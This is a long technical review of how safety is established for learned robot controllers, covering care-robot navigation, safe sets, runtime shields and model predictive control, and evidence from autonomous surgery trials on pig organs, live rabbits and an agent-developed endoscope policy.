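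Hamilton and colleagues then simulated 25,000 missions at each of 11 levels of unpredictability, from 0, where the person moved as predicted, to 1, where they were completely unpredictable. The robot could ask the person to move somewhere out of its way.

| Unpredictability | Missions completed | Missions with a request to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 95.9% | 51% |
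| 1 | 88.5% | 24% |

These completion rates don't measure safety, because a mission counted as a failure if the robot waited for ten steps in a row, even though waiting may have been the safest thing to do. In many of the difficult missions, the person stood in the middle of the home and could walk off in several directions. The robot would move only if its chance of success was at least 0.9, so it waited and kept asking. Missions with five requests succeeded only 3% of the time at level 0 but 83% at level 0.3, because a less predictable person was more likely to wander out of the way.

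Asking people to move may itself be a hazard. The robot did this in almost half the missions, even when the person was fully predictable. Someone recovering from a hip fracture might fall while getting up to make room for it. The simulation did not count falls, and it assumed that the person would cooperate, which many people with dementia would not do reliably.

The team has since tested a later version on a real robot, a TIAGo from PAL Robotics, in a home-like setting. Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, reports that it moved between rooms, fetched objects and stayed safe even when people did not behave as predicted, but gives no completion or collision rates. If the planner finds no safe route, the robot waits or asks the person to move. Stefanakos says that the predictions mainly make the robot more efficient, and that its sensors and safety mechanisms prevent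 collisions if someone moves unexpectedly. The case for the person's safety therefore depends heavily on tests of those sensors and safety mechanisms. The model checking mostly supports the claim that the robot will finish its work.

### Choosing among actions that pass a check

A route planner makes a few decisions per mission, whereas a learned policy may make several every second. Zhang, Stefanakos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Lifelong Social Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, described a robot that uses reinforcement learning to learn to cross a simulated kitchen, where chairs change position over time and a person walks around at varying speeds. The robot's software follows a loop called MAPE-K, in which it monitors the room, analyses what has changed, plans and executes, using a shared store of knowledge. A predictor estimates where the person will soon be and passes this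 to the policy. In this early version, the prediction informed the policy's choice but did not restrict it, and the researchers left safety guarantees to future work.

Zhang and colleagues later added safe-action selection, in which the robot removes actions that fail a safety check before it picks one. Suppose a policy scores moving forward at 0.9, turning left at 0.7 and stopping at 0.2, and the predicted chances of a collision are 3%, 0.4% and 0.1%. If the limit is 1%, the check removes moving forward and the robot turns left. The robot gives up some reward each time the check removes its preferred action. Consistent with this, the new method had fewer collisions in the simulated kitchen than ordinary reinforcement learning, and a slightly lower reward. That is encouraging, but a lower collision rate in simulation does not show that the rate would be acceptable in a home.

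A safety check can also keep a robot from finishing its task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a shield that replaced every risky action with a stop. The simulated robot stayed safe but got stuck before reaching its goal. A shield that predicted a few steps ahead did better, for example by sending the robot through a gate that had opened.

A safety check also needs to look far enough ahead. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre a second towards a wall 0.4 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs half a metre to stop, so it will hit the wall. Yet a check that looks only a tenth of a second ahead would find no collision and let it continue. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* gives this problem as a reason why filters that examine only the next step cannot ensure that a robot remains in control.

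### Safe sets

A safe set contains only states from which the robot can always stay safe. For the robot approaching a wall, these are the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum braking. Engineers call such a set control-invariant. If f(x, u) is the state that follows when the robot takes action u in state x, the definition is:

S is control-invariant if, for every state x in S, there is an allowed action u for which f(x, u) is also in S.

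Before each action, a runtime monitor can predict the next state and check whether it is in S. If it is, the robot takes the action its policy proposed. Otherwise, the monitor substitutes an action that keeps the robot in S, and the definition of S guarantees that one exists. A robot that starts in S therefore never leaves it, whatever its policy has learned. Engineers could retrain the policy every night without affecting the proof, as long as the robot's body, brakes and surroundings still match the model.

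This proof gives a stronger guarantee than the learned monitor for humanoid robots described earlier, which estimates how likely an emergency stop is to succeed. But the proof holds only if f predicts the robot's movements correctly, the sensors report its true state, and every state in S is free of harm. It also needs a worst-case assumption about people. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for robots working with people, includes a shield that calculates everywhere the person and the robot could be over a short period. At each step, the shield checks for a movement that would bring the robot to a safe state without touching the person. If it cannot verify a new movement, the robot follows the last verified one. In its default mode, the shield stops the robot before a collision, so it would not suit a robot that is holding someone up.

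Safe sets also matter for robots that plan several steps ahead. In model predictive control (MPC), the robot uses a model of its physics to plan a short sequence of movements, carries out the first one and plans again. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues, 2026) combines MPC with learning in a multilevel controller for a care robot. A scheduler and a planner choose tasks using explicit rules, and MPC works out how the robot should move. Learning adjusts the penalties the planner uses to compare options and can improve the model of the robot's motion, for example if the robot pulls slightly to one side when it turns. The design lets the person refuse or stop any activity.

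Kungurtsev and colleagues argue that learning from data can make accidents much rarer but cannot provide a comprehensive guarantee, because the worst events rarely appear in the data. They want guarantees to come from physics and explicit rules instead. They tested the controller in a simulation of medication delivery and meal preparation, where it adapted to the preferences of the person receiving care. Physics is a good basis for predicting whether a robot can brake before it reaches a table, but not whether a resident will swallow a tablet or hide it. The rules for that part of the task therefore depend on what carers and engineers have thought of.

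MPC alone can also produce a one-second plan that is free of collisions but ends with the robot moving too fast to stop. The usual remedy is to require each plan to end in a safe set, which is a set of states from which the robot can always continue safely. Engineers can easily find very small safe sets, such as the states in which the robot stands still, but these force it to move slowly. For most robots, they cannot calculate the largest safe set exactly, so they train a neural network to approximate it. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, explain that this approximation loses the safety guarantee unless the learned set is exactly control-invariant.

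Even a network whose only mistakes are leaving out safe states can cause this problem. Suppose it correctly includes fast, distant states but wrongly leaves out some slow states closer to the wall. The robot can still brake safely, but it has to pass through states outside the learned set, so by the strict definition the set is no longer control-invariant.

Lunardi and colleagues define broader kinds of safe set, which the robot may leave for a limited number of steps if it can return. They prove that certain MPC methods remain safe with these sets, partly because the methods require the robot to pass through the set at other points in the plan as well as at the end. If the controller cannot find a new plan, some versions can still stop the robot safely, provided that the learned set lies entirely inside a suitable control-invariant set. In simulations of a six-joint arm, the new methods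 broke fewer safety limits than existing methods did and followed their targets about as well. The team also ran one of the new methods on a real arm.

The proofs do not show that a particular neural network has learned a set of the required kind. Lunardi and colleagues expect the broader sets to be easier to certify, and their tests support this, but they have not examined it thoroughly. They also correct a theoretical mistake in one of their earlier methods, a reminder that safety proofs need independent checking. The obstacles in their model do not move, so applying the method to care would also require a model of the person.

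### Checking an adaptation before the robot uses it

Safe sets and action filters restrict what a robot does from one moment to the next. RoboSAPIENS, a European research project, aims to check larger changes, such as a new way of doing a task, before the robot adopts them. *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations* (Larsen, Ali and colleagues, 2024) adds a step called "Legitimate" to the MAPE-K loop, between planning a change and executing it.

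For the resident whose knees buckled two mornings in a row, for example, the software would monitor the load on the robot's arms, analyse why it had changed and plan a slower lift. In the new step, it would test the slower lift in a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep matched to the real robot, to check that the lift still met the safety requirements. The robot would use the slower lift only if it passed. If it failed, engineers could update the software manually.

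A second component, the trustworthiness checker, sits between this loop and the robot's ordinary controller. It enforces basic rules and looks for evidence that the loop has done the necessary checks. Larsen and colleagues include it because a change may pass the first check based on wrong assumptions about the robot's situation.

Larsen and colleagues set out a research plan and do not report test results. Their four main use cases are mostly industrial, including a robot that takes apart laptops, mobile robots on a factory floor and an autonomous ship. They also plan a small demonstration in which a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot for teaching and research, will have to cope with uneven floors and a partly blocked sensor.

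The method would be hard to transfer to care because the loop sometimes needs experiments on the real machine. The ship, for example, has to steer a zigzag course to collect data on how it moves, which is acceptable when nothing is nearby. A similar experiment to measure how far a resident can lean before she loses her balance could make her fall. Engineers would instead have to build a model of her body for the robot's digital twin, using data that her carers could collect safely.

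### When the model is wrong

A guarantee from any of these methods holds in a real home only as far as the method's model of the robot, the room and the person is right. Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues acknowledge in *Fear Field* that after a significant change in the surroundings, a shield cannot guarantee safety until its model is updated. Some models are wrong from the start. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) attributes some of its robot's inappropriate manoeuvres mainly to the planner's assumption that people want to cooperate with the robot.

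One reply is that the robot can estimate the model's probabilities while it works. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, designed such a method for a robot that puts a jacket on someone. Their model has ten states, including a possible snag, a request for help and an abandoned attempt. The requirements include a probability below 0.1 of abandoning the task and above 0.9 of finishing it. PRISM and a companion tool work out formulas for such probabilities in advance. During dressing, the robot only has to insert its latest estimates, which is much faster than running the model checker again. Leaving aside the extra weight they give to recent observations, the estimate is

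p = c/(c + k) × (initial estimate) + k/(c + k) × (observed rate),

where k is the number of observations and c is how many observations the initial estimate is worth.

In the laundry example, suppose the initial estimate is 0.1 and counts as much as 20 observations. The resident starts pacing and steps in front of the robot in two of the next five crossings. The estimate rises to 0.16, which is still below the limit of 0.168, so the robot keeps using the living room, although each trip now has a 3% chance of a collision. After ten crossings with four interruptions, the estimate reaches 0.2 and the robot switches to the hallway. If the initial estimate had counted as much as 100 observations, the robot would have taken about 30 crossings to switch. So the guarantee is least reliable just after a resident's condition changes.

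Giving recent observations extra weight shortens this delay. Without it, a robot that had made 1,000 crossings at the old rate would need nearly 300 more before its average passed the limit. *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (2025) presents a related approach, a shield that infers hidden properties of its surroundings during use. The shield substantially reduced safety violations in simulated tests, including tests with properties outside the training range, but its guarantee is probabilistic and depends on its own assumptions.

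Updating a model faster does not help if people misread it. Rafiq and colleagues calculated the probability that a snag gets worse without the robot noticing. One input, p₃, is the probability that the robot keeps watching a possible snag without acting. They describe a higher p₃ as more dangerous, but their formula gives the opposite result. If the robot spots possible snags with a probability of 0.9 at each step, raising p₃ from 0 to 0.1 reduces the risk from 52% to 9%. The model fixes the probability of starting a remedy and counts whatever probability remains as unnoticed worsening, so a higher p₃ leaves less. The formula follows correctly from the model, but a designer who relied on their description would adjust the robot in the wrong direction. Rafiq and colleagues also note that the model covers only snagging and does not fully represent the robot's physical movements.

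The other reply is to leave a margin for error by using the highest value of p that the data reasonably allow, instead of the best estimate. With five interruptions in 50 crossings, the best estimate is 0.1 and the living-room route passes. But the 95% upper limit is about 0.2, which fails, so a cautious robot takes the hallway. With ten interruptions in 100 crossings, the upper limit falls to about 0.164 and the living room becomes acceptable. Caution is therefore difficult to combine with fast updating, because a robot that uses only its last 50 crossings in order to react quickly may never have enough data to use the living room.

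Margins can also allow for errors in predicting a person's movements. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (2023) describes a filter that bases its safety distance on the size of past errors. If 95% of predictions were within 30 centimetres of the person's actual position, for example, the robot could keep an extra 30 centimetres away. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions without making the robot slower to reach its goal. But the margin is reliable only if future errors resemble past ones, and a resident who has just had a stroke may move in ways the earlier data do not cover.

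According to MIT AeroAstro, an MIT team's dressing robot instead plans a movement that is safe under more than one model of the person, for example one in which they raise an arm and one in which they lower it. If the robot has to allow for too many possible movements by the person, it may be unable to move at all. The researchers addressed this by refining the models with new data and by permitting contact if the impact would be safe, Crowe reports in The Robot Report. For a frail person, permitting contact requires a force limit that nobody has yet established.

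Both replies work best when the model has the right structure and only its numbers are uncertain. Neither can add a situation the engineers left out. The laundry model, for instance, assumes the resident is either in the robot's path or out of it. If she starts holding on to the robot for support as it crosses the room, the software may record a series of uninterrupted trips and lower its estimate of p. If something else then makes the robot brake, she may fall, although the model treats the stop as safe. A carer who sees her holding on has to report it, and engineers then have to add the new state and repeat the check before the robot crosses the room with her again.

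## Learned surgery on pig organs and live rabbits

Engineers can model a laundry robot's surroundings as two routes and a few probabilities, but nobody has an equally simple model of soft tissue, which stretches, slips, bleeds and lies a little differently in every body. Researchers who want a robot to perform surgery by itself have therefore turned mostly to learned policies, and they need physical trials to find out how those policies behave. So far they have run the trials on organs from dead animals and on a small number of live animals.

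Robots take part in almost a quarter of US operations, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), but a recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, rates most commercial systems as having no autonomy.

### SRT-H and the gallbladder

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close and cut the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies the organ with blood. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to do this part of the operation. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube and cuts between them, then does the same with the other tube. The procedure has 17 tasks, including the movements back to a home position for a new clip or instrument.

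SRT-H has two policies. Every three seconds, the high-level policy receives the five latest images from the endoscope (the camera that looks into the body) and outputs two instructions in words. One names the task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and the other gives a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. A yes-or-no flag determines which instruction goes to the low-level policy, which combines it with camera images and outputs about two seconds of instrument movement. People can monitor the instructions as they appear and override them by voice or touchscreen.

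The corrections work because the researchers also recorded how to recover from mistakes. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consist of more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, controlled the instruments. They began some recordings with an instrument in the wrong place, as if an error had just occurred, and then showed how to recover. To reuse each organ many times, they used clips that did not lock and scissors that did not fully close.

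Kim and colleagues then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data. The robot completed all 17 tasks on each without anyone correcting it. People still loaded the clips and swapped the instruments, which is normally a surgical nurse's job. In a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments less, and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

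The robot corrected its own mistakes an average of six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. Videos on the project page, *SRT-H* (2025), show three such mistakes: the gripper misses the gallbladder, the clip applier overshoots its target, and the clip applier reaches for both tubes when it should clip only one. Each time, the high-level policy issued a correction and the robot tried again.

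This ability matters because the high-level policy is often wrong. It chose the right task 97% of the time, set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time and chose the right correction, out of 18 kinds, 70% of the time. It makes 20 decisions a minute, so it sets the flag wrongly about once a minute. The robot can still succeed because it gets a new instruction three seconds later, and moving wrongly for that long usually does no lasting harm, though closing the scissors on the wrong tube would.

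Kim and colleagues ran ablations, which test a system with one part removed, to find out which parts its performance depended on. They removed the corrective instructions, the cameras on the instruments, an extra round of training for the high-level policy, and the division into two policies. They compared success, duration and recovery from bad positions, and concluded that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering.

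### What eight gallbladders can show

By the zero-failure bound, eight successes in eight operations are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. Counting tasks instead of operations gives the same limit. The robot completed 136 tasks without a failure, which limits the failure rate per task to about 2.2%. But an operation needs 17 successful tasks in a row, and 0.978 to the 17th power is about 69%. Even a robot that succeeded at 99% of tasks would fail to complete about one operation in six.

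The organs were also easier to operate on than those in a living patient. Before the training recordings, people had separated the duct and the artery from the surrounding tissue so that both were clearly visible. A third robot arm held the organ still, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. If the eight test organs were selected the same way, the result does not cover gallbladders with abnormal anatomy, in which a surgeon would most want to avoid cutting the wrong tube.

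No blood circulated through the organs, no breathing moved them, and no moisture fogged the lens. The researchers coloured some tissue with red dye, and SRT-H still performed well, although it had not trained on tissue that looked like this. The dye imitated the colour of blood, but a bleeding vessel would also fill the view again each time someone cleared it. The cameras on the instruments were too bulky for the small openings used in keyhole surgery.

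Krieger, who led the work, told the Guardian that it was "really a full procedure". The journal article claims autonomy only at the level of a surgical step, which fits the experiment better.

### Recording a surgeon's hands

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, moved from dead tissue to live animals. Their learned policy removed a rabbit's appendix, including the final cut with electrosurgery, which uses an electric current to cut and seal tissue. They believe no learned policy had used electrosurgery in a live animal before. Others had already used learned systems for simpler tasks in live animals. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that its system pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal.

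Yee and colleagues set out to address a shortage of training data. Surgeons do most keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments, and the only record left afterwards is the endoscope video. Other groups have tried to reconstruct the instruments' movements from video, but Yee and colleagues put the position error of two such systems, one of them *SurgVIL* (2026), at 6 to 12 mm. They instead attached a small logger to the shaft of the surgeon's own instruments. The logger measures the instrument's angle, insertion depth and jaw opening, and its depth readings were accurate to about 1.4 mm.

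A delay in one sensor can spoil such recordings. In an early version of the logger, the depth readings lagged by about a third of a second, while the angle readings lagged by only a fortieth of a second. A policy trained on uncorrected data would learn to push and turn at different times, although the surgeon did both at once. The researchers measured each sensor's delay against a robot arm whose position they knew, and shifted the recordings to correct for it.

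### When a closer copy is less safe

The policy's design includes DINOv3, a vision model that other researchers had already trained on general images. Engineers who reuse such a model have to decide how much of it to retrain. They can freeze it completely, or let training change the last one, two or more of its layers, called blocks. The usual way to choose is to compare offline error, the gap between the policy's predicted actions and a surgeon's recorded ones:

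offline error = (1/N) × Σ |predicted action − recorded action|,

where the sum runs over N recorded moments that the policy did not train on.

Yee and colleagues also ran each design in a closed-loop test. They built a simulator from depth images of a rabbit's organs in a training phantom, a box that stands in for the abdomen, and gave each design 16 attempts of 15 seconds. The instruments pass through trocars, narrow tubes in the abdominal wall, and should pivot there. If the robot pushes too hard, the instrument's shaft drifts away from the pivot point. A drift of more than 10 mm counted as a safety violation and ended the attempt. A full approach meant lifting the appendix, reaching the cutting site and closing the jaws on tissue.

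| Blocks retrained | Offline error | Attempts with a violation | Full approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| Last one | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| Last two | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Last three | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| Last four | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Each additional block slightly reduced the policy's offline error, the usual measure of how closely it copies the surgeon, but violations rose from 1 attempt in 16 to 11 in 16. An engineer who chose the policy with the lowest offline error would have picked the most dangerous of the five.

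Engineers calculate offline error without letting the policy act, so it has the same weakness as replaying Moxi's past deliveries. Once the policy does something different, the recordings no longer show what would happen next. If the policy pushes an instrument 2 mm too deep, the next image shows tissue in a position that may not appear in any recording, and offline error doesn't measure what the policy does there. The average also weights every moment equally, so a slightly better match during long, harmless movements can hide a worse one at the moment of contact.

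This does not explain why retraining more blocks made the robot push harder, and Yee and colleagues do not establish the cause. One plausible reason is that retraining more of the vision model fitted it too closely to the peculiarities of its training data. The 533 recordings for this stage were all made on a single day, using two dead rabbits.

When the researchers trained the chosen design on recordings with uncorrected sensor delays, its offline error improved to 0.138, but it lifted the appendix in only 19% of attempts, compared with 81% when the delays were corrected. The recordings used to measure offline error had the same delays, so the measurement could not detect the problem.

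Offline error also does not measure the effects of anything outside the network. The robot's software normally carried out three of the policy's planned actions before getting a new plan. When the researchers reduced this to one, violations rose from 19% to 69%, although the network and its offline error were unchanged. A safety case for a learned policy therefore has to cover the settings of the surrounding software, and changing one of them may require new closed-loop tests.

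These results come from a simulator that used standard values for tissue stiffness, not values measured on the organs it represents. With 16 attempts per design, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 6% and 69% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The results also don't show that a model is safe if it copies poorly. GR00T-H, a foundation model for medical robots, had the highest offline error in the comparison and violations in only 12% of attempts, but it never closed its jaws on tissue.

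### Choosing among 31 designs

Yee and colleagues ranked their 31 designs by full approaches rather than by violations, because a robot that does nothing commits no violations. The best design, with one block retrained, made 13 full approaches in 16 attempts. Its violation rate was three times that of the completely frozen version (three violations against one), but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance.

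Picking the best of many designs tends to overstate how good the winner is. If ten of the designs had all had a true success rate of 60%, there would still have been about an even chance that at least one of them scored 13 out of 16 or better. A maker can check for this by testing the winner again in new conditions. Yee and colleagues ran the winning design on two real robot arms with a rabbit cadaver for about 18 minutes in total, and the instruments never strayed more than 0.23 mm from the pivot point. This is far better than the simulator had predicted, which is good for the policy but also a sign that the simulator predicts actual violation rates poorly. The simulator may still rank the designs correctly, but the researchers would have had to run some of the losing designs on real arms to find out.

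The tests also exposed a weakness in tracking the progress of an operation. The policy's input covers only a fifth of a second, too little to show whether the appendix has already been lifted, so it also needs the current phase as an input: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. A second network was meant to identify the phase from the video. In the simulator, replacing the correct phase with this network's prediction reduced full approaches from 81% to 25%. On the real arms, the network jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds. It could not go back because the researchers had designed its output to move only forward through the phases.

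In the live animals, a surgeon therefore selected the phase by pressing a key. The phase predictor kept running, but its output matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of control steps, about as often as picking one of the four phases at random would have. The robot controlled its own movements, while the surgeon decided when to lift and when to cut. This is shared autonomy, and the results do not show that the robot could operate without a surgeon choosing the phase.

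### Acceptance gates and the conditions for cutting

For live surgery, Yee and colleagues trained the same design again from scratch. A surgeon operated on four live rabbits with the loggers attached. The surgeon mostly rehearsed the cut without current, then divided the appendix with electrosurgery in one final recording per animal. After removing recordings with poor sensor data or missing labels, the researchers had 849 demonstrations totaling 135 minutes. At most four of these record what the current does to tissue.

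Before this policy could operate, it had to achieve minimum results, called acceptance gates, that the researchers had set in advance. They no longer trusted offline error, so they based the gates on particular events. They tested the policy on the last 5% of the recordings, which it had not trained on.

| Gate | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting when the surgeon closed the jaws | Every time | Every time |
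| Firing electrosurgery when the surgeon did not | At most 0.05 | 0.019 |
| Failing to fire when the surgeon did | At most 0.30 | 0.032 |
| Timing of jaw movements | Within one planning step | Passed |
| Closed-loop gain, left and right arm | At least 0.8 | 0.86 and 0.82 |

The gates are a clear improvement on a single average. The limit for unwanted firing is six times as strict as the limit for missed firing, which makes sense because a missed firing causes a brief delay, while an unwanted one burns tissue. Setting the limits in advance also keeps researchers from loosening them once they know the score, a temptation similar to the confirmation bias that affects safety cases.

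But passing the gates is weak evidence that the policy would work on a new animal. The last 5% comes to about 42 recordings, and each rabbit supplied roughly 212, so they probably all came from the fourth rabbit, whose earlier recordings were in the training data. The gates were also easy to pass. All six versions the researchers trained passed, including some trained on only a quarter of the data. Either a quarter of the data was enough, or the gates could not detect that it was too little. A maker could test the gates by deliberately training a bad policy and checking whether they reject it.

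The same six versions are the basis for one of the study's main conclusions, that a policy for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. Half of them had first trained on the dead-rabbit recordings, which lowered offline error noticeably only when live data were scarce. This suggests that evidence from dead organs may not carry over well to live ones, which would also matter for SRT-H. But the comparison relied on offline error and on gates that every version passed, and nobody tried the policy trained on dead tissue in a live animal.

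Further protection came from the software that controlled the electrosurgery. The current could flow only if five conditions held:

1. The policy's output for electrosurgery was above a threshold.
2. The policy had requested it twice in a row.
3. The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
4. The system was armed.
5. The operator's interlock allowed it.

The second condition filters out a single stray output, and the third prevents an open instrument from burning whatever it touches. The last two let people block all firing. None of the five conditions tests what is between the jaws. If the policy had closed them on the bowel and requested current, the software would not have detected the error, and only the surgeon could have prevented an injury.

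### Operating on four rabbits

The policy operated on four other live rabbits on a single day. In each case the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, selected the phases and could take control back at any time. The policy completed three of the four operations.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
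| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Electrosurgery | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest drift from the pivot point | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None |
| Starting measurements within the range of the demonstrations | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported |

During surgery on the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm was in an awkward configuration at the handover. A joint-limit governor, a runtime monitor that keeps the arm's joints within their range, stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week, and the researchers found no visible abnormalities.

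The fourth operation counts as a failure of the whole system but not of the policy, which succeeded in all three of its attempts. That record is compatible with a policy failure rate of up to 63%. A hospital would need to judge the whole system, and its three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 25%. The fourth run is also the best evidence in the study that a safeguard worked. Stopping was safe at that moment because the instruments had not yet begun to pull on tissue and a surgeon was ready to continue, so a stop in the middle of the cut would be a harder test.

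Yee and colleagues report that the cutting jaws were closed in all 108 samples taken while the current was on. But the software blocked the current unless the jaws were closed, so this shows that the third condition worked, not that the policy chose good moments to cut. The drift measurements are more informative. The robot was set to abort at 5 mm of drift, and the policy never came near this limit. Every drift above 5 mm recorded that day happened while a person was controlling the arms remotely.

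In two of the rabbits, two of the six starting measurements were outside the range of the demonstrations, and the policy still completed the operation. This is encouraging evidence about mild distribution shift. But the policy was in control for only about 66 seconds in total, with one surgical team, on healthy animals. A person with appendicitis has an inflamed appendix, which may be fragile or stuck to other organs.

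### Learning from failed attempts

Yee and colleagues trained a policy once and then tested it, whereas *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises a policy after physical trials. The trials used a motorised endoscope, a thin flexible tube with a camera at its tip. It started 5 cm away from a 10 mm hole in a silicone model, off-centre, and had to steer through it.

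An AI coding agent based on the language model Qwen3.7-Max does much of the research. Between trials, it analyses the results, writes new policy code and prepares training data. While the robot is armed, the agent has no connection to the camera or the motors, and the policy is frozen. Separate software limits how far and how abruptly the endoscope can move. People authorise every trial, judge the outcome and hold the emergency stop.

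The first policy tried on the robot again shows that recorded data can mislead. The researchers suggested that the endoscope should align with the hole and then advance. The agent looked for evidence to support this in recordings of two other tasks, following a target and travelling through a model colon. In the colon recordings, nearly all forward movement happened when the endoscope was hardly bent. The agent therefore wrote a rule to advance if four predictions in a row called for little bending. When the agent replayed the recordings, the rule called for forward motion more often when the aim was good, as intended.

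On the real robot, the endoscope lunged forward in all 16 attempts, typically 0.15 seconds after the start. At 20 control steps a second, four predictions take about that long to accumulate. The operator pressed the emergency stop every time, and the team ended the test. The recordings contained nothing like this lunge because no one had combined the two skills in that way.

Ng and colleagues had also noticed a more basic problem with offline error. A trivial program that repeated the previous recorded action, without using the image, had a lower error than any of their real policies, even though it could not steer an endoscope. Its error was low because actions change little from one moment to the next.

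After the 16 emergency stops, the researchers asked for a single learned policy that could stop by itself, and the agent developed four generations of it.

| Policy | Successful insertions | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|
| Align-then-advance rule | 0 of 16 | 16 |
| Generation 1 | 2 of 21 | 5 |
| Generation 2 | 8 of 21 | 0 |
| Generation 3 | 14 of 21 | 0 |
| Generation 4 | 17 of 21 | 0 |
| Comparison policy trained only on its own successes | 3 of 21 | 0 |

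Generation 2 learned only from the two successes of Generation 1. After that, the agent also used failed attempts. For the last 35% of each failed attempt, and for any moment when the endoscope pushed forward while sharply bent, it changed the training target to no forward motion but kept the recorded steering. These examples taught the policy when to stop pushing, but not where to steer instead.

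Learning from failures may have contributed to the improvement, since the policy that learned only from its successes did not improve beyond 3 out of 21. But the generations also received different written instructions, and the later ones ran with different motor settings. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes. In a later test on pig tissue, giving the success-only policy the motor settings of Generation 4 raised its score from 4 to 7 out of 21, so the settings explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

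The researchers then froze Generation 4 and tested it on windpipes from six slaughtered pigs, in two groups of three. It did better than every other autonomous policy in each windpipe. The second group was a replication, which the team made fairer by alternating between policies instead of finishing with one before starting the next. In that group, Generation 4 succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts, while the other autonomous policies each succeeded in 2 to 7. Two people who steered the endoscope by remote control, one of them a novice, each succeeded in all 21.

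The replication makes it much more credible that Generation 4 is better than its predecessors and that what it learned on silicone is useful in tissue. It is weaker evidence about safety. An attempt counted as a success if the tip reached the far end without an emergency stop, even if it scraped the wall. Even for the silicone model, 21 attempts without an emergency stop are compatible with a true emergency-stop rate of up to 13%.

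Because each policy stays frozen during its trials, the team can test every generation before anyone relies on it, just as a manufacturer can test an update before sending it to a fleet of robots. But the method depends on learning from failures. The development of Generation 4 included 21 emergency stops, which did little harm because they happened on silicone models. A hospital could not collect such failures from patients, so the most informative examples will come from models and dead tissue, which do not breathe, bleed or cough.

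### The case for trying it on patients

In OODA Loop's *Surgical robots take step towards fully autonomous operations*, Krieger bases his case for autonomous surgery partly on the limits of today's robots, which have made some operations less invasive but have hardly reduced complication rates compared with ordinary keyhole surgery. Hansen and colleagues also cite a predicted shortage of about 20,000 general surgeons in the United States by 2030. A robot that could do the routine parts of an operation would let surgeons concentrate on the difficult ones.

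The rabbit study gives a practical reason for optimism, because collecting its 849 demonstrations took a single session in the operating room, with instruments that surgeons already use. If hospitals attached loggers to instruments during ordinary operations, they could record bleeding, breathing and unusual anatomy, which the pig organs lacked, without exposing any patient to an autonomous robot. Such recordings would improve the training data, but a maker would still need closed-loop tests to find out how the policy behaves in those conditions.

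Krieger expects surgeons to move into a supervisory role. He told Courthouse News that the surgeon could sit and read or listen to what the robot intends to do next, and compared this to a person watching over a self-driving car. SRT-H's instructions are in words, which suits this arrangement well as long as the movements match them. A supervisor who hears "clip the left tube" still has to check that the clip applier is heading for the left tube. Even then, a surgeon who is only watching may not be able to take over in time.

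Surgeons not involved in SRT-H have welcomed it with reservations. ZME Science reports that Nuha Yassin of the Royal College of Surgeons of England called for careful study of how the findings could lead to a safe pilot in humans. John McGrath, who chairs NHS England's robotics steering committee, said clinical use was still years away. Researchers have similar doubts about the range of tasks. *SutureBot* (2025), a project on robotic stitching, described complete autonomous suturing as an unsolved problem and noted that clipping and cutting require less dexterity.

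The number of operations needed is the larger obstacle. If surgeons cause a particular serious injury in one operation out of 200, a maker would need about 600 operations without that injury, all with the same version of the policy, to show with 95% confidence that a robot does no worse. No study of this size exists for SRT-H or the rabbit policy, and one on animals would be hard to justify.

Some of the evidence would therefore have to come from patients, so it matters which task the robot gets first. The review of gastrointestinal surgery suggests starting with moving the camera and holding tissue out of the way, since these tasks relieve surgeons of routine work without replacing their judgement. If the robot points the endoscope in the wrong direction, the surgeon has a poor view for a few seconds. The robot would also make thousands of camera movements a week, so its makers could measure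 its error rate long before anyone let it cut tissue.

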